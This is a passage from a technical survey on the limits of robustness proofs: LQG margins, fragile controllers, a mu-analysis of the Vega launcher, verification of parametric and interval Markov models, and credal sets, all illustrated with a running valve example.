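A proof of optimality can have a similar weakness. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller minimizes an average penalty for a linear system with random noise. A filter estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and a regulator acts on the estimate. If the regulator could measure the state directly, the loop would always tolerate a phase shift of 60 degrees or a halving of the gain. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there are no guaranteed margins when the filter is included.

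Doyle's counterexample has two states. Let the real gain at the plant's input be m times the value that the filter assumes. The loop can be stable only if

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{\bigl(2+\sqrt{4+q}\bigr)\bigl(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}\bigr)},$$

where q is the penalty on errors in the state and σ is the strength of the noise that the designer assumes. If both are 1, a gain 5.6 percent too high makes the loop unstable. If both are 1,000, an error of 0.09 percent is enough. The tolerance for a gain that is too low also shrinks towards zero. This was awkward because designers had often raised q or σ in the belief that it would make the loop less sensitive.

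The controller is still optimal in all of these cases. The theorem allows for every pattern of random noise but only one value of the plant's gain, so a controller that is optimal for that value can still leave the system unstable at a nearby one. Doyle concluded that LQG designers had to test the margins of each design separately, as designers using older methods already did.

### Tiny errors in the controller

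Methods such as μ-analysis include errors in the plant in the class of models, but usually treat the controller as exact. Real controllers have errors too, because digital controllers round their coefficients and analogue components vary. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, showed with examples from the literature that some optimal and robust controllers are "fragile", meaning that they become unstable after minute changes to their coefficients.

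In Keel and Bhattacharyya's best-known example, the designer wanted a loop that would stay stable if the gain rose to 3.5 times its nominal value. The controller achieved this, but a 0.08 percent drop in gain made the loop unstable. By their measure, the coefficients of another controller, designed for a magnetic suspension with a method based on μ, could tolerate a change of only 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ percent.

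Objections came almost at once. In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Mäkilä argued that the problem was already well known, that the examples were poorly chosen, and that designers could fix the problem by changing the optimization criterion or by changing the implementation. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all four points. In *Fragility and robustness puzzles* (1999), Mäkilä connected the problem with the standard ways of writing a system's equations, in which small parameter errors can move the system's poles and zeros a long way.

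Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, recalculated the tolerances and found that the magnetic suspension could withstand errors of up to 6.58 percent in every coefficient at once. The earlier figure came from dividing the smallest dangerous change by the norm of the whole coefficient vector. The largest coefficient is about 8 × 10¹⁷, so even a large change in a small coefficient looked negligible. The change that destabilized the loop reduced a coefficient of 1,468 by about 1,179, or 80 percent. *The robustness of H-infinity control*, a Cape Town thesis, found the same effect in a robot arm controller. The original measure predicted that the controller would be fragile, but the dangerous changes were more than 1,000 percent of the coefficients concerned.

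The best-known example is still fragile after the correction, since it tolerates coefficient errors of only 0.04 percent. Moreira and Basilio blame the design criterion, which measured tolerance to increases in gain but not to decreases. Designing for both gives a much simpler controller for the same plant. This controller tolerates coefficient errors of 14.2 percent and stays stable when the gain is between about 0.75 and 1.50 times its nominal value.

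Keel and Bhattacharyya exaggerated how fragile some of these controllers were, but they were right that a controller can be robust to the errors in its class and still fail under tiny errors outside it. They also reported that fragile controllers usually have very poor gain and phase margins, so an engineer who checked these would normally notice the problem. A more direct check is to treat the controller's coefficients as uncertain. Moreira and Basilio do this with the plant held fixed. A proof that covered both kinds of error would need a class in which both the plant and the coefficients could vary.

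### The Vega launcher

Vega is a light European rocket. Like most launchers, it is unstable in the atmosphere because aerodynamic forces act ahead of its centre of gravity and tend to turn it around. The controller keeps it pointing the right way by swivelling the engine nozzle. In *Structured Singular Value Analysis of the VEGA Launcher in Atmospheric Flight*, Simplício, Bennani and colleagues (2016) applied μ-analysis to the first 110 seconds of flight, using the controller settings from a launch on June 23, 2015.

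| Uncertain quantity | Permitted deviation from the nominal value |
|---|---|
| Lift for a given angle to the airflow | −60 to +15% up to Mach 1, −25 to +8% above |
| Position of the centre of pressure | ±25% up to Mach 1, ±7% above |
| Drag | −35 to +40% |
| Dynamic pressure (from the oncoming air) | −25 to +30% |
| Thrust | −10 to +15% |
| Airspeed | ±8% |
| Position of the centre of gravity | ±2% |
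| Mass | ±0.1%, widening to ±4% during flight |
| Moment of inertia | ±1%, widening to ±5% during flight |
| Time delay in the steering | ±40% |
| Frequencies of the first two bending modes | ±20% |
| Displacement and rotation in those modes | ±50% |

The class also allows for errors in the model of the nozzle's actuator, including unmodelled dynamics at high frequencies. Many quantities appear several times in the equations. The position of the centre of gravity, for instance, appears nine times on the diagonal of Δ.

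With every quantity at its nominal value, the launcher is stable throughout the analysed flight, and its control loop can tolerate a gain change of at least 6.4 decibels (roughly a factor of two) or at least 131 milliseconds of extra delay. Simplício and colleagues then computed bounds on μ at a series of times. The most detailed results are for 60 seconds after launch, when the dynamic pressure is high and the rocket is flying at Mach 2.6. At about 1.3 radians per second, both bounds rose slightly above 1, so the class failed the test for robust stability. Simplício and colleagues call this unacceptable for a launch vehicle and report that it contributed to a review of Vega's stability requirements.

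The combination is dangerous because high dynamic pressure, high lift and a displaced centre of pressure strengthen the turning force of the air, while low thrust and a shifted centre of gravity weaken the nozzle's ability to counteract it. All of these deviations are close to the ends of their ranges.

This counterexample is not fully established. Simplício and colleagues gave the real parameters complex parts of up to 5 percent, which have no physical meaning, to help the search for a lower bound. They report that the worst-case system has a pole on the verge of instability, but a conventional frequency plot of the same system shows margins of 2.1 decibels and 115 milliseconds, enough to meet Vega's requirements for off-nominal flight. They attribute the mismatch to numerical inaccuracy in the plot, though the complex parts may also have contributed.

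The combination was still worse than any of the 10,000 members of the class that Simplício and colleagues drew at random in a Monte Carlo test. They recommend using μ-analysis to direct random sampling towards dangerous regions rather than to replace it, and they stress that the worst cases are extremely unlikely.

They also looked for combinations that would worsen four aspects of performance, such as sideways drift and aerodynamic load, and ran them in a detailed nonlinear flight simulator. With wind included, the load near Mach 3 went outside the safety envelope. This result is stronger evidence of a possible problem than the value of μ alone, because the simulator was not limited to the linear equations.

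Data from the 2015 flight stayed close to the nominal simulation. This supports the nominal model, but less strongly than an independent prediction would, because the simulation used wind and roll estimates from the same flight. Earlier flights had also supplied the values and ranges for the bending frequencies. One flight under nearly nominal conditions provides little evidence about a rare combination of extremes.

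### What stayed fixed in every model of Vega

Every model in the class is linear and has constant coefficients, so the class is narrower than it looks in the table. A real launcher burns fuel and accelerates, so its coefficients change throughout the flight. Simplício and colleagues froze them at chosen moments and tested each moment separately, which they describe as an approximation to the behaviour of the whole flight.

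A system that is stable at every frozen moment can still be unstable as it changes. Suppose a system has two deviations, a and b. Under one rule, the next value of a is 2b and the next value of b is zero. Under the other, b becomes 2a and a becomes zero. Either rule alone removes both deviations within two steps, but if the rules alternate, a deviation of 1 can grow to 2, then 4, then 8. Vega changes much more slowly than this, so the danger is smaller, but the tests at separate moments do not rule it out.

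Every model used the same damping for the bending modes, 0.008, at which a vibration loses about 5 percent of its amplitude in each cycle. If the true damping were half as large, the structure would respond about twice as strongly at its resonant frequency, and no model in the class includes that possibility. To keep the calculation manageable, Simplício and colleagues also left out aeroelastic coupling, in which the air bends the rocket and the bending changes the force of the air. They modelled motion in a single plane, so rolling could not transfer motion between pitch and yaw, and they treated the controller's coefficients as exact.

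The way the parameters vary together is also an assumption. A single number shifts both uncertain bending frequencies, so no model has one frequency too high and the other too low. This could hide a dangerous case. Thrust and dynamic pressure vary independently, although a rocket with less thrust would normally fly more slowly and meet less pressure. Treating them as independent may have helped produce the worst case at 60 seconds, which combines low thrust with high pressure. Simplício and colleagues list correlations like the one between thrust and dynamic pressure among the improvements still to make.

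Other methods can include what μ-analysis omits, but they leave out other things. In *Measures and LMI for space launcher robust control validation*, Henrion, Ganet-Schoeller and Bennani (2018) analyse a launcher's attitude control above the atmosphere using a method that can handle nonlinear equations. Their model includes a limit on the steering torque and a dead zone in which the controller ignores small errors. As a first approximation, however, they dropped the time delay, which the Vega analysis had allowed to vary by 40 percent. Neither class of models includes a launcher with both a delay and a torque limit, although the full benchmark that Henrion and colleagues started from has both.

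## Verifying Markov models with unknown probabilities

Stability is a yes-or-no property, but many safety requirements are limits on a probability, like the valve's limit of 0.22. Computer scientists check such limits in Markov models, where a system moves between states at random, and they can often prove that a system meets a limit without knowing the exact probabilities. The result can depend heavily on how the analyst describes what is unknown. For the valve, the two standard descriptions give two of the worst cases above, 0.25 and 0.49.

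### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A Markov chain consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there, which is the Markov property. The valve has four states: waiting, open, harm and safe. From waiting it moves to open with probability p and otherwise to safe. From open it moves to safe with probability p and otherwise to harm.

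In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent chooses an action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities of the next states. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The valve model would become an MDP if an operator could respond to an open valve either by sending the closing signal or by sending a technician. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP is a Markov chain again.

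An analyst who knows all the probabilities can find the chance of harm by solving linear equations, because the chance from any state is the average of the chances from the states that may follow it. The methods below are for when she does not know the probabilities.

### One unknown in several places

In a parametric Markov chain, the probabilities are formulas such as p and 1 − p, and one parameter can appear at several states. Software can work out the chance of harm as a function of the parameters by removing states one at a time. When it removes the open state from the valve model, it adds a direct move from waiting to harm with probability p(1 − p). The result is the formula already used for the valve, which has a maximum of 0.25.

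Loops turn the answer into a fraction. Suppose that when the opening signal fails, the controller tries again half the time and otherwise gives up. The waiting state then leads back to itself with probability (1 − p)/2. Since the system cannot wait for ever, the software deletes the loop and divides the other probabilities by 1 − (1 − p)/2, so that they add up to one. The chance of harm becomes

$$h(p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-\frac{1-p}{2}} = \frac{2p(1-p)}{1+p}.$$

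This peaks at 0.343, when p ≈ 0.414. An analyst who checked only p = 0.5, because it was the worst value for the simpler valve, would get 0.333.

Such functions can become enormous. Jansen and colleagues describe a small family of models with n parameters in which the function has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out. Many practical cases are more manageable. For a fault-tolerant circuit with about 300,000 states, software found a function with 4,640 terms in about 90 seconds. For a network of 76 random variables with 200 parameters, it found one with 7.5 million terms in about 400 seconds. The analyst still has to find the maximum of the function over the permitted range, which is also a hard problem.

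### Covering the range with boxes

Parameter lifting avoids computing the function. It divides the range of the parameters into boxes and, within each box, lets every appearance of a parameter vary separately. The resulting model allows more behaviour than the original, but its bounds are easy to compute. Every value in a box is safe if the upper bound is within the limit, and unsafe if the lower bound is over it. Otherwise the software splits the box and tries again.

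For the valve, the chance of harm in a box from a to b is between a(1 − b) and b(1 − a). Taking the whole range as one box gives bounds of 0.09 and 0.49, which fall on either side of 0.22 and so don't show whether the valve is safe. With 40 boxes of width 0.01, the two boxes at the ends are proved safe and 32 are proved unsafe. The other six are undecided and lie around 0.327 and 0.673, where the chance of harm crosses 0.22. Smaller boxes would narrow these undecided regions.

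If the limit had been 0.26, the same 40 boxes would have been enough to prove that the valve is safe for every p in the range, because their highest upper bound is 0.255.

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of parameters. Dividing the range of each of five parameters into 40 parts would make about 100 million boxes. Software splits the ranges more efficiently than this, but Jansen and colleagues still recommend parameter lifting mainly for models with at most about 15 parameters, or models in which it matters little that a parameter appears more than once. Results also vary widely between models. On a protocol with one parameter and only 33 states, parameter lifting settled 64 percent of the range within milliseconds but only 2 percent more in the rest of an hour. A general solver for polynomial inequalities settled at least 99 percent in 15 seconds. On a circuit with two parameters,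 parameter lifting did better than the solver.

In *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of boxes by changing the model first. One of their examples resembles the valve with an extra step. The bad outcome has probability p(1 − p)q, where p is between 0.3 and 0.6 and q is between 0.6 and 0.7. The true worst case is 17.5 percent, but letting the two appearances of p vary separately gives 29.4 percent. To prove that the probability stays below 20 percent, the software needs at least six boxes. If it first merges the two steps that depend on p, it needs only one. The same change would replace the valve's two steps with a single step that leads to harm with probability p(1 − p), which ranges from 0.21 to 0.25. The software would then get the exact worst case without splitting.

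On one benchmark with 100 parameters, the improved method finished within two seconds. Without the merging step, the software could not finish a five-parameter version within an hour.

### Letting every probability vary separately

An interval model gives each transition its own range and requires only that the probabilities leaving a state add up to one. The ranges may come from trials, as described earlier. To find the worst case, software uses robust value iteration. Let Vₙ(s) be the highest chance of harm within n steps from state s, if the agent chooses its actions as well as possible. V₀ is 1 in the harm state and 0 everywhere else. For every state in which the outcome is still open, the robust Bellman update is

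$$V_{n+1}(s) = \min_{a}\; \max_{P \in \mathcal P(s,a)}\; \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V_n(s').$$

Here 𝒫(s, a) contains all the distributions that the ranges allow after action a. The update amounts to a game in which the agent picks an action and an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks the worst distribution. With ranges, nature's choice is quick to compute:

1. Sort the possible next states from most to least dangerous, according to Vₙ.
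2. Give each of them its lowest permitted probability.
3. Distribute what is left in that order, raising each state to its highest permitted probability before moving on to the next.
4. Average Vₙ using these probabilities. Do the same for every action, and keep the smallest average.

Suppose an action can lead to three states, from which the chances of harm are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The probabilities of reaching these states lie in the ranges 0.1 to 0.3, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.3 to 0.6. The lowest values add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to distribute. The first state's probability can rise by only 0.2, so the other 0.2 goes to the second. The probabilities are then 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the updated chance of harm is 0.27 + 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.46.

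For the valve, the probability of every transition ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The first update puts the chance of harm in the open state at 0.7. The second gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 in the waiting state, and further updates change nothing.

Suppose the operator can also send a technician, who closes the valve with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The signal is better at the midpoints of the ranges, where it closes the valve 50 percent of the time and the technician 45 percent. The technician is better in the worst case, failing 60 percent of the time while the signal fails 70 percent. The robust policy is therefore to send the technician, which lowers the bound from 0.49 to 0.42.

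In a model with loops, the computed values may rise towards the worst case without ever reaching it, so a calculation that stops early can understate the danger. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) presents an algorithm that bounds its error at every stage and works for many kinds of uncertainty set besides intervals.

### Rectangularity and the two valves

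The figure of 0.49 is exact for the interval model. It comes from a valve whose opening signal arrives with probability 0.7 and closing signal with probability 0.3. The parametric model excludes this valve because both signals must arrive with the same probability p.

A class is rectangular if nature can choose the probabilities at one place without restricting its choices elsewhere. In an (s,a)-rectangular class, the choices are independent across state-action pairs. In an s-rectangular class, they are independent across states but may be linked between actions in the same state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026) suggests a visual test for s-rectangularity. A class passes if, in a diagram of the model, no parameter appears on transitions out of two different states and no constraint links the parameters of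 different states. The interval valve passes this test, but the parametric valve fails because p appears on transitions out of both the waiting state and the open state.

Rectangularity allows the Bellman update to treat each state separately, but the result is conservative if the two signals have the same probability, since 0.49 is nearly twice the true worst case. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) found similar conservatism in models built from several components, such as one of aircraft avoiding a collision. The paper compares ways of bounding the products of the components' probabilities. Treating each product as a separate interval was generally fast but gave looser bounds, because it admitted combinations that the components could not produce.

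Whether 0.25 or 0.49 is the better figure depends on the hardware. A single p is a reasonable idealization if one transmitter sends both signals over the same channel in quick succession and the engineers are unsure only how good the channel is. If the signals use separate circuits, one may be in much better condition than the other, and separate ranges are more credible. Two real circuits are unlikely to be exactly equal, but they may be similar. If the two probabilities differ by at most d, the worst case is

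$$\left(\frac{1+d}{2}\right)^2,$$

for any d up to 0.4. This gives 0.25 when d = 0, 0.276 when d = 0.05 and 0.49 when d = 0.4. So it would help the engineers to measure the difference between the signals as well as each signal's own reliability. They could then use a parametric model with a second parameter for the difference, and cover both ranges with boxes. The valve fails its limit of 0.22 either way, but with a limit of 0.3 the choice of model would decide the matter.

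An interval proof also covers equipment whose reliability drifts from one use to the next, as long as it stays within the range. The parametric proof assumes that p never changes, even between the opening signal and the closing one. The interval proof's wider coverage follows from a result by Garud Iyengar, reported by Suilen and colleagues, that in (s,a)-rectangular models the worst case is the same whether the transition probabilities stay fixed or may change each time the system returns to a state. Other researchers proved the equivalent for the chance of reaching a state in an interval Markov chain.

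When the actions in one state are linked, the expected reward the agent can guarantee also depends on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, one unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9 affects two actions in opposite ways. The agent can guarantee only 55 if nature sees the action first, but can guarantee 75 by picking an action at random if nature has to choose without seeing it. Suilen and colleagues note that papers often don't state which case they assume.

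### How hard the problems are

The table combines results from Jansen and colleagues, Heck and colleagues, Grand-Clément, and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*. The chain rows concern the chance of reaching a state, and the MDP rows concern a total reward in which later rewards count for less.

| Model | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
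| Interval chain | Does every member meet the limit? | Polynomial time |
| Parametric chain, fixed number of parameters | Does every member meet the limit? | Polynomial time |
| Parametric chain, any number of parameters | Does every member meet the limit? | As hard as showing that a polynomial in many variables has no real root |
| (s,a)-rectangular MDP | What is the worst case for a given policy? | Polynomial time |
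| (s,a)-rectangular MDP | Does some policy meet the limit in every member? | In NP |
| s-rectangular MDP | Does some policy meet the limit in every member? | In PSPACE |
| MDP with any convex class | Is the worst case for a given policy below a given value? | NP-hard |

NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps only in a very long time. The three results for rectangular MDPs assume that linear inequalities define the class of models. Pérez also shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a policy in the (s,a)-rectangular case would settle a long-standing open question about parity games, a type of infinite game on a graph. Such an algorithm exists if the discount on later rewards is fixed in advance.

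Grand-Clément's proof of the last row shows why links between states make the worst case hard to compute. It starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a network of one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. A traveller moves at random along the roads and earns a reward on every visit home. The class requires the probabilities of arriving in each town to add up to one, like the probabilities of leaving it. Under this constraint, the total reward reaches its lowest conceivable value only if every return home takes as many steps as there are towns, which is possible only if the round trip exists. A fast way to compute the worst case would therefore also solve the road problem quickly.

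Proving a property for every set of parameter values is much harder than finding one set that satisfies it. Jansen and colleagues mention models with millions of states and thousands of parameters, but the largest numbers of parameters come from searches for a single set. Heck and colleagues managed 100 parameters when proving a property for every set, but this depended on a model whose structure suited their method.

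A class proof can still be faster than checking the members individually. Heck and colleagues analysed a controller for a computer's power supply with 16 yes-or-no design choices and two unknown probabilities. Checking all 65,536 designs one by one, each over the full range of probabilities, took 699 seconds. Treating the design choices as parameters reduced this to 0.62 seconds, because a single bound often settled many designs.

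Several papers extended these methods to other models and properties. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) checks whether systems that stay in each state for a random time reach a target before a deadline. Most of its benchmarks took less than a second. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) deals with properties of infinite runs, such as "every request is eventually answered". For s-rectangular classes, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tested specialized versions of the Bellman update on problems such as forest and inventory management. CPLEX, a commercial optimizer, timed out on the largest artificial examples.

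*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) covers systems whose state is a continuous quantity, so software cannot list the states. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. If a supermartingale is never negative, starts at 0.1 and is at least 1 in every harmful state, the chance of ever reaching a harmful state is at most 0.1. Such a supermartingale is a certificate that plays the same role as an invariant in a proof about a program, and one certificate can cover a whole region of parameters.

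### Several agents

When several agents act at once, a proof has to allow for the other agents' choices as well as the unknown probabilities. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two companies that share a river. At each step, each company either treats its waste water or discharges it untreated. If the water quality is normal, it becomes high when both companies treat their waste, and is equally likely to become high or low when only one does.

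Suppose first that every probability may be wrong by up to 0.05. One company acting alone can then no longer guarantee a 0.5 chance of high quality at the next step, because the true probability might be 0.45. The two companies together can guarantee a chance of at least 0.95.

In a second version, the errors are linked by a parameter x between 0 and 0.25. When only one company treats its waste, normal water becomes high with probability 0.5 + x, and high water stays high with probability 0.75 − x. The probability of both happening in succession is at least 0.375, so one company can guarantee this probability on its own. If the two probabilities could vary separately over the same ranges, the guarantee would fall to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for the same reason that the valve's bound rose to 0.49.

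If the agents see only part of the state and can remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can answer all questions of this kind. Berthon and colleagues therefore limit the agents' memory. This makes the problem solvable in principle, though the general parametric version remains very hard. Their results concern complexity, not running times.

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends the model checker PRISM-games to games in which two players move at the same time and each transition has an interval of possible probabilities. When the players' interests are directly opposed, the tool assumes the probabilities within these intervals that most favor the opponent, and verification took about as long as for games with known probabilities.

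Otherwise, the usual aim is an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A robust equilibrium must be an equilibrium for every set of probabilities in the class. He and Parker point out that a robust equilibrium may not exist even if every game in the class has an equilibrium, because different games can have different equilibria. So even when every model has a property, the players may not be able to use it without knowing which model is correct.

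### What the ranges leave fixed

Parametric and interval models both vary the probabilities on a fixed diagram. Many methods also require every member of the class to have the same possible transitions, so a range cannot include zero unless the transition is impossible throughout the class. They require this because zero can change the answer abruptly. A controller that keeps resending the closing signal will eventually close the valve if each attempt has any fixed chance of success above zero, but never if the chance is zero. The valve is therefore guaranteed to close if the range is 0.001 to 0.7, but not if it is 0 to 0.7. Heck and colleagues extended parameter lifting to ranges that include zero.

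Changing the ranges of the probabilities cannot add a transition or a state that the analyst left out. If the valve sticks 5 percent of the time even when the closing signal arrives, the chance of harm is p(1 − 0.95p), which can reach 0.263 and so exceed the proved bound of 0.25. None of the four states represents a valve that is stuck half open, so the model assigns no probability to that case.

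The Markov property can fail less visibly. Suppose the controller gets two attempts to close the valve, and trials show that an attempt succeeds about half the time. If the success probability ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, the chance that both attempts fail is at most 0.55² = 0.3025. But suppose the closing circuit is damaged half of the time, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 when it is damaged and 0.9 when it isn't. The average is still 0.5, but both attempts fail with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41.

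An interval proof still holds with some memory of this kind, as long as the probability stays within its range whatever happened before. Here it leaves that range, because a first failure makes damage likely and lowers the second attempt's chance of success to 0.18. An analyst who suspects damage can split the open state into two, one with a working circuit and one with a damaged circuit, and give each its own range.

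## Credal sets: reasoning with a set of probability distributions

Splitting a state in two helps only if the analyst knows how one event is related to the next. If she suspects that the valve's two signals influence each other but doesn't know how, she can drop the independence assumption and consider every joint distribution that fits what she does know. This set of distributions is called a credal set. Philosophers and statisticians developed credal sets to represent belief when evidence is limited, so the theory also covers how to make decisions with them and how to revise them.

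### Bounds and betting prices

A credal set K is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Closed means that K includes its own boundary, so a worst case exists. Convex means that if P and Q are in K, so is every mixture λP + (1 − λ)Q with λ between 0 and 1. If f is a quantity that depends on the outcome, its lower and upper expectations are

$$\underline{E}[f] = \min_{P \in K} E_P[f], \qquad \overline{E}[f] = \max_{P \in K} E_P[f].$$

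When f is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, these are the event's lower and upper probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses an example by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, while the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3. A single distribution that gave each colour 1/3 would not show that the proportion of red is known and the proportion of blue is not.

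The usual justification for credal sets concerns betting. Bruno de Finetti assumed that a person has one fair price for each bet, at which she would buy or sell it, and showed that coherent prices behave like probabilities. C. A. B. Smith questioned the single price in 1961, and Peter Walley built a full theory without it in a 1991 book. In Walley's theory, the lower expectation is the highest price a person would pay for a bet, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which she would sell it. She would pay nothing for a ticket that pays $90 if the marble is blue, and would sell it for no less than $60.

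The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* lists the conditions for coherent buying prices. A bettor must be willing to pay at least the minimum a bet can return, doubling a bet must double its price, and she must pay at least as much for two bets together as for the two separately. For example, a blue ticket and a yellow ticket are each worth nothing to her alone, but the pair is worth $60 because one of them wins with probability 2/3. Prices meet these conditions exactly when they are the lower expectations of some set of distributions.

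That set need not be convex, but making it convex does not change the prices. The expected value under a mixture lies between the expected values under its components, so adding mixtures never changes a lower or upper expectation. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives this as the reason for considering only closed convex sets. The philosopher Isaac Levi instead argued for convexity on the grounds that someone who suspends judgement between two distributions should not rule out the compromises between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* finds this argument unclear, and points out that a compromise may not preserve an independence that holds under both distributions.

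Suppose one valve has p = 0.3 and another has p = 0.7, each with independent signals, and a fair coin decides which to install. Each signal then arrives with probability 0.5, but both arrive with probability (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29, rather than the 0.25 that independence would give, because the arrival of one signal makes it more likely that the valve with p = 0.7 was installed. A convex set therefore cannot express "the signals are independent, with unknown p". This does not affect the worst-case chance of harm, which is still 0.25 if we take all the independent valves with a single p and add their mixtures.

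### The valve without independence

The worst case does rise if the signals may depend on each other in any way. There are four possible outcomes: both signals arrive (with probability a), only the opening signal arrives (h, which is harm), only the closing signal arrives (c), or neither does (n). What the engineers know is

$$a+h+c+n=1, \qquad 0.3 \le a+h \le 0.7, \qquad 0.3 \le a+c \le 0.7,$$

with no probability below zero. If both signals have the same probability, then also h = c.

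Finding the largest h under these constraints is a linear program, because h and every constraint are sums of the unknowns with fixed coefficients. The permitted distributions form a polyhedron, and a linear quantity reaches its maximum at a corner, so an algorithm can move from corner to corner until no neighbour is better. The solver can also output a way to combine the constraints into a proof of the bound that anyone can check.

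For this valve the proofs are short. If h = c, then 2h = h + c ≤ 1, so h is at most 0.5. If the two probabilities may differ, then h ≤ a + h ≤ 0.7. A distribution reaches each bound:

| Outcome | Same probability | Probabilities may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals arrive | 0 | 0 |
| Only the opening signal arrives (harm) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Only the closing signal arrives | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Neither arrives | 0 | 0 |

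In both worst cases, exactly one signal arrives every time, as would happen if the transmitter had enough power for only one of them. The lower probability of harm is zero in both cases, because the signals may instead always arrive or fail together.

The same bounds follow from a general rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If all we know about two events is their separate probabilities, then

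$$\max\{0,\,P(X)+P(Y)-1\} \le P(X \text{ and } Y) \le \min\{P(X),\,P(Y)\}.$$

If X is "the opening signal arrives" and Y is "the closing signal fails", and each signal arrives with the same probability p, then the probability that X and Y both occur is at most min(p, 1 − p). This bound peaks at 0.5, when p = 0.5.

Independence cannot go into the linear program, because it requires multiplying unknowns, but the engineers may not need it. Suppose tests show that the closing signal fails in at most 31 percent of the cases in which the opening signal has arrived. This is the linear constraint h ≤ 0.31(a + h), and since a + h is at most 0.7, the chance of harm is at most 0.217. The valve then meets its limit of 0.22 however the signals depend on each other, which testing the closing signal on its own could not have shown.

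### Mixtures without weights

A credal set contains the candidate models and their mixtures, and unlike a Bayesian prior it gives them no weights. If the chance of harm is 0.1 in one model and 0.2 in another, a Bayesian who trusts them equally uses 0.15, while the credal set contains every value from 0.1 to 0.2. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a learning agent that averages hypotheses where it has grounds for weights. Otherwise it pools them and evaluates each action by the hypothesis under which it does worst.

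Mixtures matter in practice when somebody can create them. For example, a regulator might require AI models to score at least 80 percent on each of two tasks. One model scores 70 and 100, another scores 100 and 70, and both fail. A company that chooses between them at random for each query scores 85 on both tasks and passes, without improving either model. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove that a regulator can design licences that attract every compliant provider and deter all others if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a credal set. The non-compliant distributions in this example don't form one, because mixing two of them can produce a compliant distribution.

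Researchers in machine learning often build a credal set from the predictions of several models, as Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) describe in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*. The lower probability of an event is then the lowest prediction. If three models predict harm with probabilities 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the set covers every probability from 0.10 to 0.20, but not 0.25.

### Combining imprecise models

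Engineers usually assemble large models from smaller ones, and the bounds depend on whether the parts share an unknown. In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) consider a program that tosses a fair coin. It returns red or green after heads, and red or blue after tails, with an unknown probability of red in each branch. If both branches share the same unknown, green and blue are equally likely, so a bet that wins $10 on green and loses $10 on blue has an expected value of zero. If each branch has its own unknown, the expected value can be anywhere from −$5 to $5.

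In the standard treatment, an unknown may depend on the results of earlier steps, so running two unrelated parts in a different order can change the credal set. Liell-Cock and Staton avoid this by naming every unknown, so that uses of the same name share one probability while different names vary separately. They prove that the resulting set always lies inside the standard one, so the bounds are at least as tight.

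*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) turns the idea into a programming language. The software finds exact bounds by trying every combination of the named unknowns' extreme values, which takes 2ᵏ runs for k unknowns. For example, if a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, four runs give bounds of 0.36 and 0.81 on the probability that it arrives. With a separate name for each signal, the valve's bound is 0.49.

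The valve with one p for two independent signals does not fit this scheme. The compiler rejects a program that uses a name twice on the same path, because the second use could mean either the same draw or a new one with the same probability. The valve needs a new draw, and checking only the extremes would then be a mistake, since 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.21 but the values between them do not.

Other recent work concerns the foundations. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) uses domain theory, a branch of mathematics that computer scientists developed to describe partial information and how it is refined. In this framework, a credal set is partial information about a distribution, and narrowing the range of p from between 0.3 and 0.7 to between 0.30 and 0.32 refines it. The framework also allows incomplete descriptions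 of the events themselves. *Probability Filters and Desirable Gambles* (2026) replaces the set of distributions with constraints on probabilities, which avoids some of Walley's criticisms of credal sets.

### Choosing an action

The maximin rule picks the action with the highest lower expectation:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \min_{P \in K}\; E_P[r(a)],$$

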